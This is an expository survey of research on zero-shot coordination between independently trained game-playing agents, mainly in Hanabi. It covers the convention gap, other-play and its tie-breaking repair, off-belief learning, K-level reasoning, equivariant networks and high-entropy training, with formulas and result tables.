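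Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. After subtracting the cards in view, the player counts eight unseen cards that fit the hints, three of which are playable. The literal probability of failure is therefore 5/8. If players often play cards like this one and fail much less often than that, they must be using more than the literal content of the hints.

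For $N$ plays, let $\hat{p}_i$ be the literal probability that play $i$ fails, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it does fail and 0 if it succeeds. The convention gap is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal use this measure to compare people with five levels of trained agents. Level 1 agents learn to take earlier moves literally, and agents at each later level can infer more from them. The human figures come from 9,017 plays in 425 games on hanab.live.

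| Players | Predicted failures (%) | Actual failures (%) | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4 | 5.3 | +26.16 |
| Level 1 | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4 | 3.0 | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1 | 2.2 | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3 | 2.5 | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1 | 2.4 | +21.68 |

Agents at higher levels play cards that look riskier on a literal reading, yet they fail less often than level-1 agents. The gap between expected and actual failures can also be broken down by situation, which is its main advantage over a score drop. About three-quarters of the level-5 gap comes from cards that an agent plays immediately after its partner gives a colour hint about them. A colour hint gives no information about rank, so 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. The agents seem to have learned that a colour hint means "play this card".

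Human players use the finesse, a convention in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card. The agents hardly use it. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played a card they had received no hint about, right after a colour hint about another card. A literal reading of the hints predicted that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but only 5.7% did. The study did not pair these players with level-5 agents, but if they played together, the finesse would be an obvious place to look for misunderstandings.

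The measure can also show where a mixed team goes wrong. When level-5 agents played with level-1 agents, they still treated colour hints as a signal to play, although their partners' hints didn't carry that meaning. Of those plays, 13.3% failed, compared with about 1% when both partners were at level 5. These mistakes left the mixed teams with an average of 19.33 points, below the 21.09 averaged by two level-1 agents.

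Something similar may happen to people. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which people played with hand-written agents. When these people played cards that no hint had touched, 84.3% of the plays failed, compared with a literal prediction of 72.2%. Pairs of people on hanab.live failed on only 22.3% of such plays, against a prediction of 68.5%. Perhaps the people in the experiment expected their artificial partners to follow conventions that those partners didn't use. But the two groups were different players with different experience, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

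Players with a larger convention gap do not necessarily play better. People on hanab.live had a larger gap than level-5 agents but averaged 18.52 points, compared with the agents' 24.16. A situation's contribution to the gap also does not measure how much the players depend on it. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the average score fell by only about two points, and many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. When they blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the average score by 1.84 points, presumably because the agents could no longer use one situation to make up for another.

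There are also limits on what a positive gap can prove. Fukushima and colleagues show that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- the shuffle is fair;
- the player uses only what the game has revealed;
- the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points over about two million plays. A gap clearly different from zero therefore means at least one condition failed. On hanab.live, players might have used chat or the timing of a move, which would break the second condition. If the first two conditions hold, a non-zero gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but that information need not come from a convention. In one simulation, the gap was +15.5 points when the partner hinted playable cards and the player played whatever card the hint touched.

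For this reason, Fukushima and Puphal treat conventions as an interpretation of a positive gap, not part of its definition. A gap near zero is also inconclusive, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed has a gap of zero whatever the partner does, and because positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out.

A convention also requires that some other regularity would have worked as well, and the convention gap does not measure this. Giving hints about playable cards is so useful that agents from many separate runs might learn to do it. Such agents could have a large gap and still cooperate well when they first met. In one such case, Fukushima and Puphal paired level-4 with level-5 agents in all 25 combinations of five seeds at each level, and the teams averaged 23.80 points even though both partners had convention gaps of about 19 percentage points.

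## How does other-play avoid arbitrary choices, and where does it fall short?

Other-play is self-play in which the two partners see the game under different labels during training, and those labels change at random from one game to the next. The partners earn little reward from a convention that depends on a label, because they don't share the label.

### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues start from the set of all the game's symmetries, written $\Phi$. A relabelling $\phi$ belongs to $\Phi$ if it leaves the rules as they were. For all states $s$ and $s'$ and every joint action $a$, this means

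$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$

where $P$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ and $R$ is the reward. The same must hold for the probability of each observation. If a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ after a history $\tau$, the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ takes $\phi(a)$ after $\phi(\tau)$.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average score over all relabellings of the partner, with equal weight on each:

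$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right].$$

The training program draws a random relabelling for each agent at the start of every game. Each agent sees the game and chooses actions in its own labels, and the program translates each action back to the original labels before carrying it out. Everything else is the same as in self-play, so other-play works with almost any self-play algorithm.

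The program has to draw each agent's relabelling separately. If both agents received the same one, their score would be the same as in self-play, and "the lever that appears third" would still work as a convention. In Hanabi, each agent sees the five interchangeable colours in its own random arrangement. If an agent hints blue to mean "play your first card", its partner may see it as any of the five colours, so the partner will usually misread a code that gives each colour its own meaning.

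The lever game shows how this changes what agents learn. Suppose each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls one of the nine levers worth 1. Swapping those nine among themselves changes nothing in the rules, so two agents that both choose among them match one time in nine after shuffling. The other-play score is therefore

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

Two agents that always pull the odd lever score 0.9 under other-play. A pair that always pulls the third lever scores 1 in self-play but only 1/9 under other-play, because the partner's "third lever" could be any of the nine identical levers.

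The formula also has a lower peak at $q = 0$. Its slope is negative until $q$ reaches 10/91, or about 0.11, and an agent that pulls all ten levers equally often starts at 0.10. An algorithm that climbs the slope could therefore end up at the lower peak, even though always pulling the 0.9 lever scores much higher. Hu and colleagues report that their other-play agents did coordinate on the 0.9 lever, both in training and with agents from other runs.

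The three-action game that Forkel and colleagues use works the same way. If a pair always takes the first action, shuffling lowers its average score from 2 to 0, so other-play favours the third action, which still scores 1.

In both games, one option differs from all the others. When no option stands out, other-play prevents an arbitrary choice but provides nothing to replace it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests this with a game in which two agents must privately pick the same card out of five. Agents trained together through self-play learned to match every time, but agents from different runs matched no more often than chance. Other-play agents, whose views had the colours and positions shuffled, stayed at chance even with their own partners. In a second task, the agents could collect an apple only by loading it together, and several apples were equally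 good targets. Other-play narrowed the gap in score between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but also lowered the score with familiar ones.

### Why designers might agree on other-play

Hu and colleagues argue that designers who can agree only on a learning rule should choose other-play. They treat the choice of rule as a game, in which two learning rules form a meta-equilibrium if neither designer could raise the expected score by switching to another rule.

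The proof uses the fact that relabelling both partners in the same way leaves their score unchanged. We can therefore apply a further random relabelling $\phi_1$ to both partners without affecting the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2)))\right].$$

Applying one symmetry after another gives a third symmetry. If $\phi_2$ is equally likely to be any member of $\Phi$, so is the combination of $\phi_2$ and $\phi_1$. The right-hand side is therefore equal to

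$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right],$$

which is the average score when each partner draws a relabelling independently.

When designers have no common labels, a designer's rule is as likely to produce one relabelled version of a policy as any other, so each designer effectively contributes a random mixture of these versions. Other-play finds the policy whose mixture scores highest. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other meta-equilibrium has a higher score.

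The proof covers designers who want the same outcome, know every symmetry of the game and use training that finds the best policy. It doesn't cover a partner trained by ordinary self-play, who would never pull the 0.9 lever. The proof also holds only if the other-play objective has a single best policy, apart from relabelled versions of it. Treutlein and colleagues noticed that Hu and colleagues had assumed this without saying so, and that it is sometimes false.

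### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to both of their Hanabi training methods, SAD and SAD with the prediction task, and kept the same four network designs and three seeds.

| Base method | Cross-play with ordinary self-play | Cross-play with other-play | Other-play agents with their own partners | Other-play cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 15.32 | 23.93 | 18.28 |
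| SAD with the prediction task | 17.65 | 22.07 | 24.06 | 22.49 |

The improvement lowered self-play scores by 0.04 points or less. In the lever game, by contrast, an agent has to give up a tenth of its reward to be compatible with strangers. Hanabi seems to have many strategies that score about 24 points, and some of them don't depend on a colour code.

The prediction task alone raised cross-play scores slightly more than other-play alone. Combining them worked best, but other-play added only 4.4 points for agents that already had the prediction task, compared with 12.8 for agents that did not. The two changes probably remove many of the same conventions, since an agent that acts on what it can deduce from the visible cards has less need for a colour code.

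Without the prediction task, agents trained with other-play still scored 8.6 points lower with partners from other runs than with their own. Agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other runs, while agents with larger networks learned a wider range of strategies and scored lower with those partners.

Hu and colleagues found one of the remaining conventions by looking at how agents responded to each hint. The agent with the best cross-play score used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to save a card, or to narrow down the options before a rank hint. The partner it scored worst with used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours cannot disrupt that convention, because the convention treats all colours alike. Another run could just as well learn that any colour hint means "play your first card", and agents from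 the two runs would misunderstand each other's colour hints every time.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to how they implemented other-play in Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it may instead come from a fundamental problem with the objective, which can have several best policies that don't work together. The fifth-card code fits their explanation because it shows that agents can learn incompatible conventions that colour shuffling leaves intact. But nobody has shown that the policies behind the gap are tied for the highest other-play score. For some of them, training may have stopped short of the best policy.

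### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play with the 20 board game club members, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deal could not favour either agent.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Games lost early |
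|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 15.75 | 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 1.18 | 85% |

The other-play agent won on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If neither agent were better, it would do at least this well about 0.4% of the time, leaving out the ties. That is good evidence of a difference between these two agents, but weaker evidence about the two training methods, because the trial used only one agent of each kind. The agents also came from different training projects, so shuffling may not be the only difference that mattered. Nearly half of the games with the other-play agent still ended when the team lost its last life. Hu and colleagues describe the numbers as preliminary.

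*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, 2021) found no statistical difference between people's scores with an other-play agent and their scores with SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules. People still preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork, and generally viewed the other-play agent negatively.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with 241 people and eight agents, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both. The researchers had already paired the agents with a pool of Hanabi programs built by different methods. The other-play agent, which had also trained on the prediction task, had the highest average score in those games, at 16.40, but people gave it a low rating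 as a teammate, comparable to SmartBot's.

Siu and colleagues think one reason may be the agent's habit of playing cards it should already know are unplayable. Their participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. When a completely random agent was excluded, an agent's average score with unfamiliar programs did not correlate significantly with its teamwork rating. So a method can make agents compatible with other agents and still produce partners that people don't like to play with.

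### Repeat or switch?

To examine the proof more closely, Treutlein and colleagues turned the problem of having no common labels into a formal game between designers, which they call the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the same task with randomly assigned labels and trains a pair of agents on it. The game then translates the policies back to a common set of labels and combines the first agent from one designer with the second agent from the other. If both designers use the learning rule $\sigma$, their payoff is

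$$U(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[ J\left(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(2)}_2\right) \right],$$

where $\pi^{(i)}$ is designer $i$'s pair of policies after translation, and the average covers both the random labels and the accidents of training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the rule that makes this payoff as high as possible. If other-play were always optimal, it would solve the problem for every task.

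The counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Without common labels, the players can only guess in the first round, so they match half the time and average 0. If they pull different levers, both repeating or both switching would produce another mismatch. Since nothing distinguishes one player from the other, the best they can do is choose at random again, which also averages 0.

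If they do match, they have a lever in common and can use it to match again. They could both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either plan earns 1 in the second round, so its expected total is

$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5.$$

Shuffling the labels cannot determine which of the two plans to choose. Each shuffle lasts for the whole game, and "the lever we both pulled" and "the other lever" refer to the same levers whatever their labels. Both plans are therefore optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected total falls to −0.5. Goyal and Janssen had found the same clash in repeated games with two actions.

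Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of agents on this game with other-play. One plan emerged in about 51% of the runs and the other in 49%. Agents from different runs averaged −0.03, about what they would have scored by guessing in both rounds. The clash disappears in the version with ten levers, because players who match can still repeat their choice but can't both switch to "the other lever" when there are nine others.

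A second example, with three levers and three rounds, adds a difference between the players. In each of the first two rounds, the players earn 1 if they both pull the first lever or both pull the second, and lose 1 otherwise. In the third round, they earn 1 if the first player pulls the third lever, whatever the second player does. This extra task distinguishes the players, so they can now recover from a mismatch if one switches while the other stays.

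Nothing in the game indicates which player should switch. Runs can also differ on whether to repeat or switch after a match, so there are four kinds of optimal policy. All four appeared in the 320 training runs, with shares of 44%, 21%, 19% and 16%. Agents from the same kind of run can expect a total of 2, but agents from different runs averaged 0.90. A cue that distinguishes two players can help them coordinate, but they still need to agree on what the player in each role should do. Similarly, in the Hawk-Dove contest, the difference between holder and newcomer doesn't by itself determine who yields.

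### Breaking the tie

Treutlein and colleagues repair other-play by adding a rule for choosing among its best policies. Each designer runs other-play several times, ranks the resulting policies with a function everyone has agreed on, and keeps the highest-ranked one.

The function must give the same answer whatever labels a designer uses. Treutlein and colleagues first number the actions in each game's record by order of first appearance, so "left, then left" and "right, then right" become the same record. A neural network with random weights then assigns a number to each record, and a policy's rank depends on its average number over many games. The numbers have no meaning, but designers who create the network from the same seed will get the same ranking.

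The table shows the average score between separate runs, each of which chooses from a given number of policies.

| Policies to choose from | Two-stage lever game | Game with different roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary other-play) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Theoretical best | 0.50 | 2.00 |

More policies help because a designer can keep the preferred kind only if at least one run has produced it. In the two-stage game, each additional run roughly halves the chance that no run has produced it.

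Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem, and that no designer gains by switching to another rule if the others use it. No rule can beat the best possible other-play score, because designers without common labels cannot avoid having their labels shuffled. Ordinary other-play may score lower when separate runs produce different policies. Tie-breaking adds a shared ranking of policies, so the runs produce compatible ones and reach the best score.

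Even so, Treutlein and colleagues don't regard this as a satisfactory solution to zero-shot coordination. The designers no longer choose a lever arbitrarily, but they still have to agree on an arbitrary seed. Only four of the 20 seeds tried for the ranking network ranked repeating above switching, although Treutlein and colleagues consider repeating the more reasonable policy. With any of the other 16, everyone would switch after a success. Switching works just as well among designers who share a seed, but a stranger who didn't know about the arrangement would probably repeat.

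Another objection comes from the game with different roles, where other-play always has one particular player switch after a first-round mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues find this choice arbitrary and would prefer both players to pick at random, as players do in the two-stage game. Random picking averages 1.5 instead of 2, so it cannot be part of an optimal solution to the label-free problem. They conclude that the problem needs to change, because an optimal solution to it can still rely on arbitrary choices.

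This depends partly on what designers can arrange. Treutlein and colleagues accept that tie-breaking could be useful if a central authority recommended one ranking to everyone, or if designers shared a natural bias, such as a preference for simpler policies. Their second game suggests that designers could also choose the kind of policy that training produces most often, but this would work only if their training methods favoured the same kind.

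Their revised problem lets designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or seeds, which rules out a shared ranking network. Each designer writes a separate program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task. Designers could still share the idea "repeat what worked", since it makes sense in many tasks. However, the revised problem no longer has a precise mathematical form, so nobody can prove that a method solves it. Treutlein and colleagues wonder whether a different definition of symmetry could remove the need for tie-breaking. Harsanyi and Selten's definition treats so many situations as equivalent that players cannot build on a success. Other-play's definition allows them to, but they may do so in incompatible ways.

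The revision also affects how to read cross-play scores. Most researchers compare runs of the same code that differ only in their seed, which the revised problem would not allow. A high score between such runs shows that the method is insensitive to the seed, but the code may still contain choices that another developer would make differently.

### The symmetries have to be known

Other-play can only shuffle the labels that its designers know to be interchangeable. Hu and colleagues assume that the symmetries are given with the task, and Forkel and colleagues call this the method's big drawback. This is a minor problem in Hanabi, where anyone who reads the rules can see that the colours are equivalent. For a driving task with cameras and moving traffic, nobody has a list of the symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues point out that finding a game's symmetries is as hard as the graph isomorphism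 problem, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. Some methods learn symmetries from experience, but Forkel and colleagues note that these symmetries are only approximate and that the method they discuss may not find every symmetry.

Designers can easily miss some of the arbitrary choices that other-play needs to cover, as results from the cooking game OvercookedV2 show. In the Demo Cook Simple kitchen, Gessler and colleagues applied other-play by shuffling the labels of the two recipe ingredients, and their agents scored an average of 47 with partners from other training runs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports an average of 117 with the same shuffling, after replacing the fixed map of the kitchen with a view centred on each cook. With the fixed map, agents had also formed conventions about particular locations, which shuffling the ingredient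 labels could not prevent.

The new view seems to account for most of this improvement. Ordinary self-play agents with the same view averaged 104, and the difference from 117 is within the margin of error. Other-play may therefore add little if the designers overlook the labels that agents base their conventions on.

A developer who uses an incomplete list can also miss the problem. Suppose a developer knows that eight of the nine full-value levers are interchangeable but leaves out the ninth. Other-play then treats the ninth lever as unique, and since it pays 1 instead of 0.9, the best policy is always to pull it. All of this developer's runs number the levers the same way, so they can all learn to pull the ninth and score 1 with one another. A second developer with a complete list would train agents to pull the 0.9 lever. When agents from the two developers met, they would score 0, although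 each developer's cross-play tests had shown no gap.

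## What other training rules bring separate runs to the same convention?

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and even a complete list leaves some choices open. In Hanabi, for example, shuffling the colours cannot settle whether partners should point out playable cards by colour or by rank. Off-belief learning needs no such list. Instead, it fixes in advance how an agent interprets its partner's past moves (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, *Off-Belief Learning*, 2021).

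### Fixing what past moves mean

In self-play, each partner adapts to the other, so any code they both follow can persist. Off-belief learning breaks this feedback loop with a fixed base policy, $\pi_0$. The agent chooses each move as though $\pi_0$ had produced all past moves, but it expects everyone to follow the new policy, $\pi_1$, from then on.

Let $\tau^i$ be everything agent $i$ has observed, and let $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ be what the agent would believe about the hidden facts if all past moves had come from $\pi_0$. The value of an action $a$ is then

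$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[ R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau') \right],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the expected score from the next position if everyone plays $\pi_1$. The new policy takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$. The constant $T$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the agent favours the best action.

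Hu and colleagues prove that each base policy $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one new policy. Their proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move there is no future play to consider and $\pi_0$ fixes the beliefs, so each action has a single value and the formula gives a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities determine the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Training runs from the same base policy can therefore differ only through errors in learning, whatever their seeds.

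The usual base policy moves at random. A random partner doesn't choose its hints for a reason, so the agent learns only a hint's literal content. Hu and colleagues call the result an optimal grounded policy. They prove that, as $T$ approaches zero, any base policy that ignores private information gives the same result, so developers don't need to agree on the exact base policy at this level.

This agent is level 1. Training again with level 1 as the base policy produces a level-2 agent, which interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Repeating this process produces higher levels.

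### One hint at two levels

Suppose the green stack in Hanabi has reached 1, and a player learns from a hint that one of their cards is green. The only green card the player can see is the 1 on the stack. Their card could be any of the other nine (two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5), and only the 2s are playable.

A level-1 agent treats the hint as a random move. A random partner is no more likely to point out a green 2 than a green 4, so the probability that the card is playable is 2/9, or 22%. The agent would normally wait. Its partner can give a second hint showing that the card is a 2, so the agent knows it is safe to play. Level-1 agents learn to give this second hint because they expect their partners to make good use of facts.

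A level-2 agent knows that level-1 agents don't give hints at random. They often start with the colour or the rank of a card they want their partner to play. Suppose a level-1 agent in this position would hint green 60% of the time if the card were a 2 and 10% of the time otherwise. These rates are invented, but with them the probability that the card is playable becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{9}(0.6)}{\tfrac{2}{9}(0.6) + \tfrac{7}{9}(0.1)} \approx 0.63.$$

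One hint may now be enough. A level-2 partner expects a green hint to be read this way, so it has more reason to give one when the card is playable and less reason when it isn't. If it hinted green for 90% of playable cards and 5% of unplayable ones, a level-3 agent that received the hint would put the probability that the card is playable at 84%.

By this stage "green" means "play this card", the kind of meaning a self-play pair might also invent. But each run of off-belief learning builds the code from the same literal starting point in the same steps. This also explains why the convention gap grows with the level.

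### The price of literal play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They earn 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light that has no fixed meaning, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

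Self-play agents used the light and scored 10 with their own partners. When agents from ten different runs were paired with each other, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10, because their runs had given the light opposite meanings. Level-1 agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner. This was half the score of a matched self-play pair, but higher than the average of about zero that self-play agents scored with unfamiliar partners.

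In Hanabi, agents can recover most of the loss at higher levels. The table gives average scores over five runs. The last three columns give scores with partners that the method did not produce: one that mostly hints colours, one that mostly hints ranks, and one that copies human moves from an online games site.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With colour hinter | With rank hinter | With human imitator |
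|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

The best ordinary self-play method in the same study averaged 24.27, so playing without conventions lowers the score by a little over three points. Level 4 scores only 0.17 points below that method in self-play, and its cross-play score is two points higher than other-play's. Other-play's high score with the rank hinter is misleading because that partner is one of the five other-play agents.

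Separate runs agree on a code, but a partner trained by another rule may not share it. Between levels 2 and 4, scores with the colour hinter rose by three points, while scores with the rank hinter fell by 1.5.

Developers would also have to agree on how many levels to train. Fukushima and Puphal found that a level-5 agent paired with a level-1 agent scored lower than two level-1 agents playing together. In the game with the pet, the higher levels also began to differ between runs, although in theory they should have been identical. Hu and colleagues explain that some situations come up rarely in training, and each new level amplifies the errors of the one below.

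The proof of uniqueness covers only games in which players take turns. If two players choose levers at the same moment, there are no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players choose one after the other, with the first choice hidden from the second player. Developers must then agree on the order, since it may change the policy.

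The result can be poor even with an agreed order. In the lever game with one odd lever worth 0.9, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine full-value levers looks slightly better than the odd one. At a low temperature, the second player picks one of the nine at random. The first player expects this and does the same. Every run learns the same policy, but the players match only one time in nine. Other-play leads them both to the odd lever.

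Off-belief learning also requires a simulator. To evaluate a move, the training program samples a hidden situation that fits the agent's observations and the base policy, then plays the game forward from there. This is easy in a card game with known rules but harder in open traffic.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, starts from the same random policy but does not need sampled situations. The level-1 agent learns the best response to a random partner, level 2 learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Each level uses the one below it both to interpret the partner's past moves and to predict its future ones, while off-belief learning uses the lower level only to interpret past moves.

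This difference hurts performance in the game with the pet. A random Bob would guess no better after seeing the animal, so a level-1 Alice has no reason to give up reward to remove the barrier. In Hu and colleagues' test, she ended the game for a reward of 1, and agents at higher levels adopted arbitrary light signals and never learned to remove the barrier.

Early attempts at K-level reasoning in Hanabi also did badly. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) traced much of the problem to the training schedule. Researchers usually train one level for a day, freeze it, and then train the next. Cui and colleagues trained all five levels at once, so each agent had to respond to a partner that was still changing. They also tried adding a final agent that learned to play with every level, but mostly with the top two.

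| Version | Self-play | Cross-play | With human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| All at once, with the final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

In the first row, the top agents scored as poorly with one another as with copies of themselves. Agents at neighbouring levels shared the private codes. Under the old schedule, a level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with its own partner and about 20% of games with the others. Training all levels together reduced the rate with other partners to 0.6%.

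Cui and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. A changing partner puts the agent in a wider range of situations, so it gets more practice with unfamiliar positions. The partner's moves are also less consistent over the course of training, so the agent can infer less from them and has to rely more on what the hints literally say.

Developers who adopt this method need to agree on the random starting policy, the number of levels and the schedule, but they don't need a list of symmetries or a simulator that can sample hidden situations. The best version's self-play score is less than a point below that of other-play. Cui and colleagues also claim the best score with a human imitator, 16.59 compared with 16.00 for level-4 off-belief learning. This lead is uncertain because Hu and colleagues had reported 16.76 for level 4 with their own human imitator.

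### Symmetry in the network

Another way to prevent arbitrary choices is to design agents that cannot make them. A policy is equivariant if relabelling everything the agent sees relabels its actions in the same way, so that $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every symmetry $\phi$. An equivariant Hanabi agent can't give each colour a separate meaning. If it takes a blue hint to mean "play your first card", it must read a red hint the same way in the matching position.

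*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), by Darius Muglich and colleagues, applies this idea to the neural network that chooses the actions. The simplest way to make any policy equivariant is to average it over all the relabellings:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} \pi(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)).$$

Hanabi's five colours can be arranged in 120 ways, so the sum has 120 terms. Averaging turns an agent that always pulls the third of nine identical levers into one that pulls each of them a ninth of the time. This removes the arbitrary choice, but the agent would need further training to prefer the lever worth 0.9.

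Other-play encourages an agent to respect the symmetries, while an equivariant network is built to respect them even before training. Its designers still need to know what the symmetries are, and they need some way to choose between incompatible equivariant policies. For example, "repeat the lever that matched" and "switch to the other lever" both treat two levers alike, so an equivariant network could learn either one.

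In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), Muglich, Forkel and colleagues replace a handwritten list of symmetries with an algorithm that learns symmetries that other-play can use for shuffling. Developers would no longer have to agree on a list, but their algorithms would have to find compatible symmetries. The learned symmetries are only approximate, so two developers could still end up shuffling with different ones.

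### High-entropy training

A simpler method changes one number in ordinary self-play. The entropy of a policy measures how random its choices are:

$$\text{Ent}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a).$$

A policy's entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation gives the agent a bonus for randomness during training, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha$. Forkel and colleagues found that a much larger coefficient than usual can bring separate runs to the same policy.

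The game with two equal levers shows how this works. Suppose the agents pull the left lever with probabilities $p$ and $q$. With the bonus, learning stops when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2q-1}{\alpha}, \qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{2p-1}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.25, training can settle with both agents pulling left about 98% of the time or both pulling right about 98% of the time. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the only solution is for each agent to pull left and right equally often, because the bonus cancels the feedback that would otherwise turn a small accidental preference into a convention.

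Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of limited length has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy is equivariant under all the game's symmetries, even if nobody has listed them. The proof applies to agents that store a separate set of probabilities for every situation and follow the exact gradient of the objective. An earlier version also covered noisy learning steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture. Practical agents use neural networks and noisy estimates, so the evidence for them is experimental.

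The bonus must also reward randomness in the current decision without encouraging the agent to seek situations where it can be more random later. Suppose the three-action game with payoffs of 2, −2 and 1 had an extra round after a score of 2, with ten choices that made no difference. A bonus that counted future randomness would reward the agent for reaching that round, so increasing the bonus would push the agent towards one of the two arbitrary conventions. Standard policy-gradient code already rewards only the randomness of the current decision.

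A policy above the threshold may be too random to play well, so after training, Forkel and colleagues make each agent always take its most probable action. In the original three-action game, agents trained with a coefficient of 1.2 or more preferred the safe third action and were fully compatible. The table below gives the results for Hanabi, where the low coefficient is 0.01 and the high one is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

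| Number of players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Making agents compatible lowers their self-play score by only 0.03 points with two players, but by about 0.8 with five. A different network design reduced the five-player drop to about 0.4 and raised the cross-play score to 23.59. Each result comes from only four or five runs, but the differences in cross-play are far too large to be due to chance.

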